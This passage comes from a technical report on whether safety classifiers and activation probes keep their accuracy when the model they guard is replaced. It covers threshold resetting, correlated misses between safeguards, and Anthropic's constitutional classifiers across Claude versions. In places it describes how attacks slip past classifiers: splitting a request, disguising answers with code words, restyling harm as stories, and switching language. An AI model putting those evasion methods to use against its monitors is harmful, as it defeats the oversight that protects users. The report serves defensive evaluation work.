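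An operator can easily repeat this experiment by choosing phrases that the new model uses, such as its standard disclaimer, adding them to about 100 harmful answers that the classifier flags, and counting the reversals. Running the unchanged answers through the classifier again shows how many reversals are noise. If the true reversal rate were 12%, as with Llama Guard 4, a test of this size would almost always detect it.

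### Languages

A new guarded model may write well in languages that the classifier handles poorly. In the Qwen Team's tests, for example, WildGuard did much worse on Arabic answers than on English ones. More generally, a more capable model can produce output that a weaker classifier cannot interpret.

Comparing a classifier's scores across languages can mislead when each language has its own set of texts. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, all 18 classifiers scored higher on traces for Chinese prompts than for English ones, and 17 did on final answers. WildGuard's F1 on answers was 74.7% in Chinese and 68.1% in English, but it seems unlikely to be better at classifying Chinese text. The two languages had different prompts, so the Chinese outputs may have been easier to judge or more often harmful.

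A paired test avoids this problem. The operator translates the same harmful and harmless answers into each language that users write in, has fluent speakers check that the meaning has not changed, and compares the classifier's verdicts. A second set should contain answers that the guarded model wrote directly in each language, because translations tend to lack slang, local references and mid-sentence switches between languages. If the classifier flags harmful answers in English but misses them in another language, translating answers into English before classification may help, though this adds some delay and can lose meaning.

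### Choosing the test

| Kind of output | How the miss shows | Test that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The answer is a refusal, but the trace contains usable instructions | Label and score traces separately from answers |
| Long answer or trace | The classifier flags a passage alone but not within the full text | Classify the text in short windows and as a whole |
| Tool-use record | The final message is harmless, but a tool call does damage | Write the same harmful case as a chat and as a tool log |
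| Output judged under a written policy | The verdict stays the same when the policy changes | Run one record under a policy that forbids the action and one that allows it |
| Partial compliance | A refusal or disclaimer comes before real help | Compare four answers to one request, from plain refusal to help with a disclaimer |
| Unfamiliar style | Harm passes as a story or as teaching material | Restyle flagged answers, or add the model's usual phrases to them |
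| Another language | The classifier flags an answer in English but not in translation | Classify the same answers in each language, then answers written in that language |

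## Setting the threshold and estimating what still reaches users

A threshold that suited the old model may be wrong for the new one, because the classifier may score the new model's answers differently and a different share of them may be harmful.

Suppose a threshold of 0.80 flagged 0.5% of the old model's harmless answers. The new model gives more detail about medicines and computer security, so 2% of its harmless answers score above 0.80. A million harmless answers would then produce 20,000 false alarms instead of 5,000. If the new model's harmless answers score lower instead, the old threshold is too high, and the classifier misses harmful answers that a lower threshold would catch with an acceptable number of false alarms. If the classifier rescores each answer as it grows, greater length alone can also increase the share of answers flagged, because a longer answer has more chances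 to cross the threshold.

### Resetting the threshold

The operator can set a new threshold in four steps:

1. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate, say 0.5%.
2. Run the classifier on a random sample of the new model's answers to ordinary traffic, and set aside the harmful ones.
3. Find the score that only 0.5% of the harmless answers exceed. In a sample of 10,000, this is just below the 50th-highest score.
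4. Measure recall at that threshold on harmful answers from the new model.

Setting aside harmful answers matters most when they are fairly common. If 1% of answers are harmful, a threshold that flags 0.5% of all answers can catch at most half of the harmful ones.

The operator can do this without labelling all 10,000 answers, by sorting them by score and labelling from the top down until they have found 50 harmless ones. If the sample contains 100 harmful answers and the classifier catches 70, this takes about 120 labels. Mixing in some low-scoring answers stops the labellers from guessing what the classifier decided.

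A much smaller sample would be too imprecise. With 10,000 harmless answers, the true false-positive rate at the new threshold is probably between 0.37% and 0.65%. With 1,000, the threshold depends on only five answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.0%.

The harmless text should come from the operator's own traffic, because a threshold chosen on one collection can flag a quite different share of another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the thresholds of seven classifiers to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an activation probe set to block 1% of general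 instructions blocked 26% of a benchmark's harmless prompts, which its makers had written to resemble harmful ones.

Rescaling the classifier's confidence makes no difference once the operator resets the threshold in this way. Temperature scaling, for example, keeps the answers in the same order, so the classifier flags the same ones at the new threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can improve only if the order changes.

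Some classifiers give scores too coarse for fine adjustment of the threshold. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard bunched so tightly near 1 that Karne's threshold for it was within a hundred-millionth of 1. As a result, numerical noise changed between 17% and 25% of the verdicts from one run to the next. An operator with such a classifier can take a majority vote over several runs, as Karne did, but this multiplies the compute needed.

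### One million requests to two models

The next example compares two guarded models that each answer a million requests. The operator has reset the threshold for each model so that the false-positive rate is 0.5% for both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Harmful answers caught | 900 | 7,000 |
| **Harmful answers that reach users** | **100** | **3,000** |
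| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,950 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 15% | 59% |

Thirty times as many harmful answers reach Model B's users, because the model produces ten times as many and the classifier misses three times as large a share of them. Yet precision has almost quadrupled. Most flags are now right, so an operator who looked only at precision or the flagged answers could conclude that the classifier had improved and the change of model had gone well.

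The number of harmful answers that reach users is

requests × base rate × (1 − recall)

so a higher base rate requires higher recall. To let through only 100 of Model B's harmful answers, the classifier would need a recall of 99%.

Model B's higher base rate is also a reason to reconsider the tolerable false-positive rate. Suppose a lower threshold raised the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1% and recall by 5 points for either model. The operator would get about 5,000 extra false alarms with each model, but would catch 50 more harmful answers from Model A and 500 more from Model B. That is about 100 extra false alarms per extra catch for Model A and 10 for Model B. An operator who thought 0.5% was the right balance for Model A should probably accept more false alarms for Model B.

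Errors in measuring recall and the base rate carry over into these estimates. If the operator knew Model A's recall only to within 5 percentage points, between 50 and 150 harmful answers could be reaching users. Uncertainty about the base rate would widen that range.

As a rough check, the operator can label 3,000 unflagged answers from each model. About nine of Model B's should be harmful, and probably none of Model A's. Even if the operator finds none, about 1,000 harmful answers per million could still be getting through, so this check can reveal a high rate but can't confirm that the rate is much lower than 1,000 per million.

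### Requests that the guarded model fails to refuse

The recall figures above count only harmful answers, so they exclude requests that the guarded model refused. Developers usually measure an input classifier's recall on a set of harmful prompts, many of which the guarded model would have refused anyway. Catching those adds little protection, so the useful figure is recall on the prompts that the guarded model would answer harmfully.

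This can be much lower than the overall figure, because the model and the classifier may fail on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for two layers of protection. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If each layer misses 10% and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 1% gets past both. At a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 3.7% (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09).

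Suppose the two layers are the guarded model's own refusals and an input classifier, and users send 1,000 harmful prompts. The table shows what happens at a correlation of 0.3.

| | Prompts | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 900 | 837 | 63 | 93% |
| Model answers | 100 | 63 | 37 | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

An operator who knew only the overall recall of 90% would expect 10 harmful answers to reach users, but 37 do.

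Karne measured this gap on 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, with each request written in three versions that asked for the same thing. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 of the requests in one version and only 12 in another. Karne drew eight answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as answered if at least one complied. Repeated sampling matters because a model that complies one time in ten would seem safe in most single trials but has a 57% chance of complying at least once in eight tries.

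The next table covers the version that Gemma answered most often, with each classifier's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Recall when Gemma refuses | Recall when Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 63% | 55% |

All four classifiers did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. Karne's checks make it unlikely that this was only because those requests were milder, and so more reasonable to answer and leave unflagged. With the four classifiers' results combined, the gap appeared in all eight categories of harm. Gemma refused the bluntest version of 344 requests but answered at least one other version. For 86% of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

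The problem is hard to see from AUC alone. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.85 for distinguishing these prompts from the harmless ones, but it caught only about a quarter of the requests that Gemma answered.

Lowering the threshold helped some classifiers far more than others. The table shows the percentage of those 344 requests that each classifier missed as the false-positive rate rose.

| Classifier | 0.1% false positives | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
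|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 93% | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 100% | 71% | 48% | 30% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 87% | 51% | 39% | 23% | 11% |

An operator who could tolerate 5% false positives would get much more protection from WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, but Llama Guard 3 would still miss most of these requests. The percentages apply to a test set built to vary the wording, and ordinary users may phrase harmful requests differently.

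Karne then put the same classifiers, with the same thresholds, in front of Qwen3-32B. Their scores stayed the same, but Qwen3-32B answered more of the prompts. It refused 470 requests in their bluntest version but answered them in another, compared with 344 for Gemma. Qwen3Guard missed 293 of Qwen3-32B's 470 and 245 of Gemma's 344. Its recall rose from 29% to 38%, but 48 more requests got through. The other three classifiers followed the same pattern. A more compliant model also answers requests that are easier to catch, so recall can improve even as more harm reaches users.

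### Overlap between safeguards

Adding another classifier helps less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two language models that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions still missed 5.2% when combined. If their misses were independent, the combined rate would have been 1.1%. However, combining one of the models with a set of fixed rules came close to the rate expected under independence.

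A second classifier also adds false alarms. Two classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless prompts may together flag nearly 2%, so the operator has to raise both thresholds to keep the total at 1%. Karne tried this with all 21 pairs of seven classifiers, flagging a prompt if either one did. The best pair missed 163 of Gemma's 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. Averaging the two classifiers' rankings worked better for one pair, which missed 133, but no other pair beat the best single classifier.

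Alotaibi and Ahmed investigated where such overlap comes from. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, and tested them on 100 harmful requests under adversarial conditions. The safeguards included an 8B guard classifier, two activation probes and several simpler methods. For each pair of safeguards, they measured how strongly a request getting past one correlated with it getting past the other.

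Correlations between the safeguards other than the guard classifier ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because two separate runs against Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair was clearly above that baseline. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how readily the unguarded model complied with each request, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from the model being guarded, which complies with some requests much more readily than others. The guard classifier's correlations with the other safeguards were only 0.01 to 0.11, but it blocked nearly everything, which left too few misses to show much overlap.

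For Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses far more, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the average correlation. Few requests succeeded, so the baseline ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, which was too unstable for a useful comparison. A correlation measured on one guarded model may not hold for another.

A probe's block rate can overstate how much it protects a model. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a version of one of the activation probes for each model. The Llama-2 version blocked 514 of 800 adversarial prompts, compared with 30 of 800 for the Vicuna version, but nearly all of those 514 would have failed without it. Outcomes on Llama-2 with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965.

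Testing safeguards one at a time also gave estimates that were too optimistic. When Alotaibi and Ahmed separately tested the six safeguards other than the guard classifier on Vicuna, 47% of the requests got past every one of them, but 57% got past all six working together. For Llama-2 the figures were 1.3% and 6.3%. Separate testing underestimated false refusals too. At least one of the seven safeguards, tested alone, led to a refusal on 60% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, but the full set refused 83%. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, which changes what the others act on. The operator should therefore make the final measurement on the complete system.

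### The same guardrails on Llama-3 and Vicuna

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested the same guardrails on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. The table gives the percentage of adversarial attempts that produced a seriously harmful answer, averaged over nine test sets. GuardReasoner is a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Guardrail | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
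| None | 23.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 22.7 | 50.6 |
| Llama Guard on answers | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| WildGuard on prompts | 14.3 | 18.5 |
| WildGuard on answers | 15.8 | 22.5 |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| GuardReasoner on answers | 14.1 | 19.2 |

The guardrails ranked in nearly the same order for both models, but the amount of harm that remained differed. With Llama Guard checking answers, Vicuna still produced more than twice as many harmful answers as Llama-3. With GuardReasoner, the gap was only about 5 points. A strong classifier can thus make up for much of the difference between a cautious model and a compliant one, most of which remains with a weak classifier.

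When used to check prompts, WildGuard let through an average of 35.2% of adversarial prompts for both models. Harmful answers were still more common with Vicuna, which refused fewer of the prompts that reached it.

When GuardReasoner checked the models' answers, it reduced harmful results by 41% for Llama-3 and by 70% for Vicuna. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may block attempts that the guarded model would refuse anyway, so it would add less when the model is cautious. But much of the difference between the two models comes from one test set, on which at least 90% of attempts succeeded against both even with GuardReasoner checking the answers. Without that set, the reductions are 74% for Llama-3 and 82% for Vicuna.

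The comparison is also imperfect because the prompts in six of the nine test sets could differ between the models. On the three sets with identical prompts, GuardReasoner still cut the average rate of harmful answers more for Vicuna (78%) than for Llama-3 (56%).

An operator moving GuardReasoner from Llama-3 to Vicuna could not have predicted the guarded rate of harmful answers from the Llama-3 test alone. The measured rate on Vicuna was 19%. Assuming the same rate as on Llama-3 would have given 14%, and applying the 41% reduction seen on Llama-3 to Vicuna's unguarded rate would have given 39%.

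## A worked case: constitutional classifiers on successive Claude models

Anthropic has used one basic method to build safety classifiers for a series of Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* and apply it to two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues describe later systems for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get it to answer most of the harmful questions in a field.

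### How Anthropic builds the classifiers

The method starts with a constitution, which is a written list of content to forbid and content to allow. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic turns the list into classifiers in five steps:

1. A helpful-only model, which Anthropic has trained to help but not to refuse, writes requests in each category. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out accidental refusals.
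2. Automated tools vary the texts without changing their meaning, for example by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. For some of the classifiers, a language model also writes new jailbreak attempts.
4. Anthropic adds harmless texts collected from contractors.
5. It fine-tunes an input classifier and an output classifier on the result.

When Sharma and colleagues included training texts generated from the list of allowed content, the classifiers' robustness rose by more than 40%.

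The input classifier gives its verdict as a next-word prediction, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier reads only the answer and produces a score after every token, so that the application can stop a harmful answer partway through. Each score is an estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if not), training minimises

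L = λ · L_NTP + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), for k = 1 to T

pₖ is the score after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ, which helps the classifier keep its general language ability.

The score itself changes form during training:

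pₖ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₖ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ))

The function σ turns the raw score z into a probability. At first ω is 0, so pₖ is the score of token k alone. Over the first three quarters of training, ω rises to 1, after which pₖ is the highest score among the first k tokens. If the first three tokens score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, then p₃ is 0.3 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end. The final form matches how the application uses the classifier, because one score above the threshold stops the answer and a later low score cannot restart it.

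### Which parts depend on the guarded model

| Part | Dependence on the guarded model |
|---|---|
| Constitution | None, unless the new model can do harm in ways that the list does not cover |
| Synthetic requests | Little, though different jailbreaks may work on different models |
| Synthetic answers | Indirect: they resemble the guarded model's answers only as far as the helpful-only model writes like it |
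| Input classifier | None for its scores, because it reads only prompts |
| Output or exchange classifier | Its accuracy can change with the guarded model's text |
| Thresholds | Direct, if Anthropic sets them by how many refusals the classifiers add |
| Activation probe | Complete, because it reads the guarded model's activations |

The helpful-only model that generated the synthetic answers is a source model for the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues do not name it, but they used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check that altered prompts kept their meaning. If the same model generated the training answers, the first classifiers guarded a close relative of their source model, which would make transfer unusually easy.

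Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same data. The version that had only been pretrained gave the best classifiers, and the version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless gave worse ones. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches a model broad ideas of harm that conflict with a narrow policy. For instance, the model might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons. A developer therefore has no obvious reason to build the classifier from the finished model it will guard.

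### The first three pairings

Anthropic fine-tuned its prototype classifier from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard the same model. It invited 405 people to attack the system, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

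However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Its robustness is therefore weak evidence of how robust the classifiers would have been at a usable threshold. Building the classifiers from the same model they guarded did not prevent the false alarms.

Anthropic next fine-tuned classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the same model. Their false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%, and fewer of the earlier attacks succeeded against them. This is the opposite of a transfer test, because the model underlying the classifiers changed while the guarded model stayed the same. The switch to Haiku probably did not cause the improvement, since Anthropic also improved the training data and thresholds, and larger classifiers were more robust in a separate experiment. The attackers had also designed their prompts to beat the prototype,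 so the newer classifiers faced an easier test.

The third pairing used Haiku-based classifiers, trained on the chemical-weapons constitution, to guard an updated model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Sharma and colleagues tested the pairing on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from the augmented training data. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the guarded system blocked 95%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

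The added refusals were more common in chemistry. The model refused 3.6% of harmless chemistry questions from real users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier exam-style test. So false alarms may rise if a new guarded model is better at chemistry and attracts more chemists, even if the classifiers' accuracy on each kind of question stays the same.

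A classifier that stops an answer partway through can also fail by stopping it too late. In a test on 10,000 outputs, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases (1.17% of the total) the part that the user would already have seen was harmful. This share probably depends on how the guarded model writes. The classifier has less time to act when a model opens with the essential details than when it starts with a long introduction.

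The guarded model, the constitution, the training data and the test all changed between the second and third pairings, so the results don't measure transfer from one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the other.

### Setting the thresholds

For the third pairing, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds. They chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits on harmless prompts:

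- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals than the unguarded model on WildChat conversations with several turns;
- a false-positive rate of at most 5% on WildChat prompts with one turn;
- at most 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

Whether the classifiers stay within a limit on added refusals depends on the guarded model, because blocking a prompt the model would have refused adds no refusal. Suppose the classifiers flag 60 of 10,000 harmless conversations, and the model would have refused 20 of those. The classifiers then add 40 refusals, or 0.4 points, which is within the first limit. If a new model would have refused only 5 of the 60, the increase is 0.55 points, which exceeds that limit, so the operator would have to raise a threshold. The operator can therefore end up loosening the classifiers for a model that refuses less, even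 though such a model may need stricter ones.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule for their first two systems, setting the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The systems guarded different models and had different designs, so the gap could have several causes.

### From separate classifiers to an exchange classifier

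Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that worked against separate input and output classifiers. In the first, the attacker scatters a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble it, so the input classifier may not recognise it. In the second, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example with substitute words whose meaning is clear only from the prompt. An output classifier that sees only the answer may miss the harm.

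An exchange classifier can catch both, because it reads the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that their input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it instead of training a new one. If this was the same trained classifier that had screened prompts for Sonnet 3.7, using it to check prompts and answers for Opus 4 is the closest either paper comes to moving a finished classifier to a new guarded model. The new arrangement cost 50% more to run, because it read the answers with a larger model than the old system used.

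To reduce computation, Anthropic built a two-stage system for Opus 4. A small classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags only trigger a second check.

The final system guards Sonnet 4.5 and replaces the small classifier with an activation probe, which is almost free to run because the guarded model has already computed the activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

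z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 66%. The probe's score therefore affects the verdict as well as which exchanges get a second check.

This design ties the system more closely to its guarded model. If Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.5, the Haiku-based classifier could still process the new model's text, but the old probe would receive activations from a model it was not trained on. Anthropic could run the same labelled exchanges through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting activations. It would then have to recheck the weights and thresholds, since the new probe's scores might be higher or lower than the old one's.

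### Cost, robustness and refusals

Anthropic had people attack all four systems. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Running costs are relative to the first system.

| System | Guarded model | Running cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Production refusals |
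|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is very large and does not depend on rare events. The final system's refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5.

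The vulnerability rates are much less certain because they rest on few discoveries. If the first two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about one time in four. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the first system, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence of an improvement if the discoveries were independent, but one skilled attacker may find several related weaknesses.

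Testers also found fewer of the most serious attacks on the later systems. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the first system were universal jailbreaks that got at least half the detail on all eight questions. The exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours to find, and the final system had none. In the bounty programme on the two-stage system, no attack matched an unprotected model's detail on all eight questions. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

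### Does the change of guarded model affect the comparison?

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the first two systems they compare also guard different models, Sonnet 3.7 in the first and Opus 4 in the second. They doubt that this matters much, because the earlier paper found that a system's robustness depended mainly on the classifier.

The evidence comes from a random tenth of the prompts that people had used to attack the prototype. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against the normal safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. (These success rates are low partly because attackers had often reworded the forbidden questions into different ones.)

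For this guarded model, the classifiers stopped far more attacks than safety training did. But every test with a classifier used the same guarded model. The only comparison between models, helpful-only and safety-trained, used no classifiers, so the figures cannot show how well the classifiers would work on another model.

The guarded model could also greatly affect the comparison, even if it is the less important factor overall. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the classifiers and the guarded model gives a useful answer. In the prototype test, the classifiers let through about one in 28 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If they let through the same share when guarding a second model that gave useful answers to 7% of the attacks instead of 14%, the overall success rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.25% without any improvement in the classifiers.

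The vulnerability rates for Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 differ by a factor of only 2.1, so a modest difference between the models themselves could account for the whole gap. In the guardrail tests described earlier, attacks on the unguarded models succeeded 2.7 times as often against Vicuna-13B as against Llama-3-8B. Conversely, if Opus 4 was easier to exploit than Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier improved robustness by more than the table suggests.

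The prototype was also unusually strict. A pair of classifiers that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic will influence the result more than one that refuses less than 0.1%. The improved Haiku classifiers had even lower attack success at a false-positive rate of 1.74%, so strictness is not the whole explanation. But that rate is still more than 20 times the refusal rate of any later system.

The guarded model can also affect how easily the classifier detects an attack. Sharma and colleagues were surprised that their output classifier did better on held-out jailbreaks than on familiar ones. They suggest that some of the held-out jailbreaks made the guarded model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. A more capable model might follow the same instructions and produce a fluent answer that the classifier misses.

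Cunningham and colleagues measured how much such attacks reduce a model's accuracy. Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. They tested only Opus 4, so they could not tell whether newer models lose less accuracy. If newer models do, the same attack would become more useful to the attacker and perhaps harder to detect.

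The two systems that guard Opus 4 had almost identical vulnerability rates, but they are hard to compare because both the tests and the classifiers differed. Between the two tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with grading guides, and changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks. No two rows of the table differ only in the guarded model.

Anthropic could test the remark directly by putting the same exchange classifier, with the same threshold, in front of Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 and running the same attacks on both. Until someone does, the best support for the exchange classifier's advantage is how it works, since its input includes the context that makes a disguised answer intelligible. The remark is probably right that a good classifier matters more than the choice between two Claude models, but that does not justify ignoring the guarded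 model when explaining a twofold difference.

All the guarded models in both papers are Claude models. The papers are good evidence that a developer can apply the same method to successive models, using new classifiers and tests. They are much weaker evidence that a finished classifier would stay accurate on a new Claude model, and weaker still that it would stay accurate on another company's model, whose text is likely to differ more.

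### Safeguards for the Fable models

In June 2026, Anthropic addressed the same problem in a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, by launching it with safeguards that redirect flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure covers several subjects, including cybersecurity, and counts whole sessions, so it is not comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate for Sonnet 4.5.

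Anthropic then changed the safeguards twice without replacing the model. Fable 5 became unavailable after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. It returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). An outside observer comparing block rates in June and September could easily have attributed such a large fall to a new model.

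The new model, Claude Fable 5.1, arrived in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it describes two decisions. For biology, Anthropic deployed the model with the same safeguards as Fable 5, because it judged that Fable 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This decision concerns how much protection the model needs and doesn't show the classifiers' recall on Fable 5.1's answers. "The same safeguards" could also mean either unchanged classifiers or retrained ones that apply the same policy.

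Anthropic updated the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1. Because the model was more capable in this area, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. It also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. The updated safeguards still produced fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 at its launch. This does not show that the classifiers transferred well, because the policy, the classifiers and the guarded model all changed together.

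Anthropic also sells the same models to vetted customers under the name Mythos, with looser safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the two November versions are one model. Comparing them would isolate the effect of the safeguards, but testing whether a classifier transfers requires keeping the safeguards fixed and changing the model.

By late November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the company had found the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic separately delayed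 training its next model by at least six weeks, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links to work on security and alignment.

Amodei's explanation concerns the standard the classifiers must meet, which can rise even if their accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier with 95% recall is just good enough for the current model, and a harmful answer from the next model would do four times as much damage. If both models produced the same number of harmful answers, the classifier could miss only a quarter as many from the next model without increasing the expected damage, so its recall would have to rise to 98.75%. Even a classifier that transferred perfectly, keeping its 95% recall, would be inadequate for the next model.

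## Classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations

An activation probe may not run at all when the guarded model changes, whereas a text classifier still runs but may lose accuracy. The probe takes the guarded model's internal activations as input, and another model's activations are different. How well a probe transfers depends largely on whether the new model is unrelated to the old one, a successor trained from the same base, or the same model after a routine update.

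### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer it holds a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, which are the token's activations. They encode information about the token and the text before it, and sometimes this includes whether the text is harmful. A simple probe works as follows:

1. The guarded model processes a prompt or writes an answer as usual.
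2. The application copies the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the stack.
3. It averages them over the tokens to get a single list of numbers, x.
4. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant.
5. The application turns the result into a probability and compares it with a threshold.

If w is the list of weights and b the constant, the score s and the probability p are

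s = w·x + b and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a model had only three numbers per token, and that these averaged (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) over a prompt. A probe with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and a constant of −0.6 would give a score of 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

To train the probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the guarded model, saves the activations and fits the probe's weights to them. A few hundred texts can be enough.

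A probe takes very little compute to run. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, so the probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 8 billion. A text classifier the same size as the model would need another 8 billion. Google's researchers estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as the classifier.

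Unlike a text classifier, a probe that judges only prompts can score the same prompt differently when the guarded model changes, because different models produce different activations for it.

### Why a probe does not fit another model

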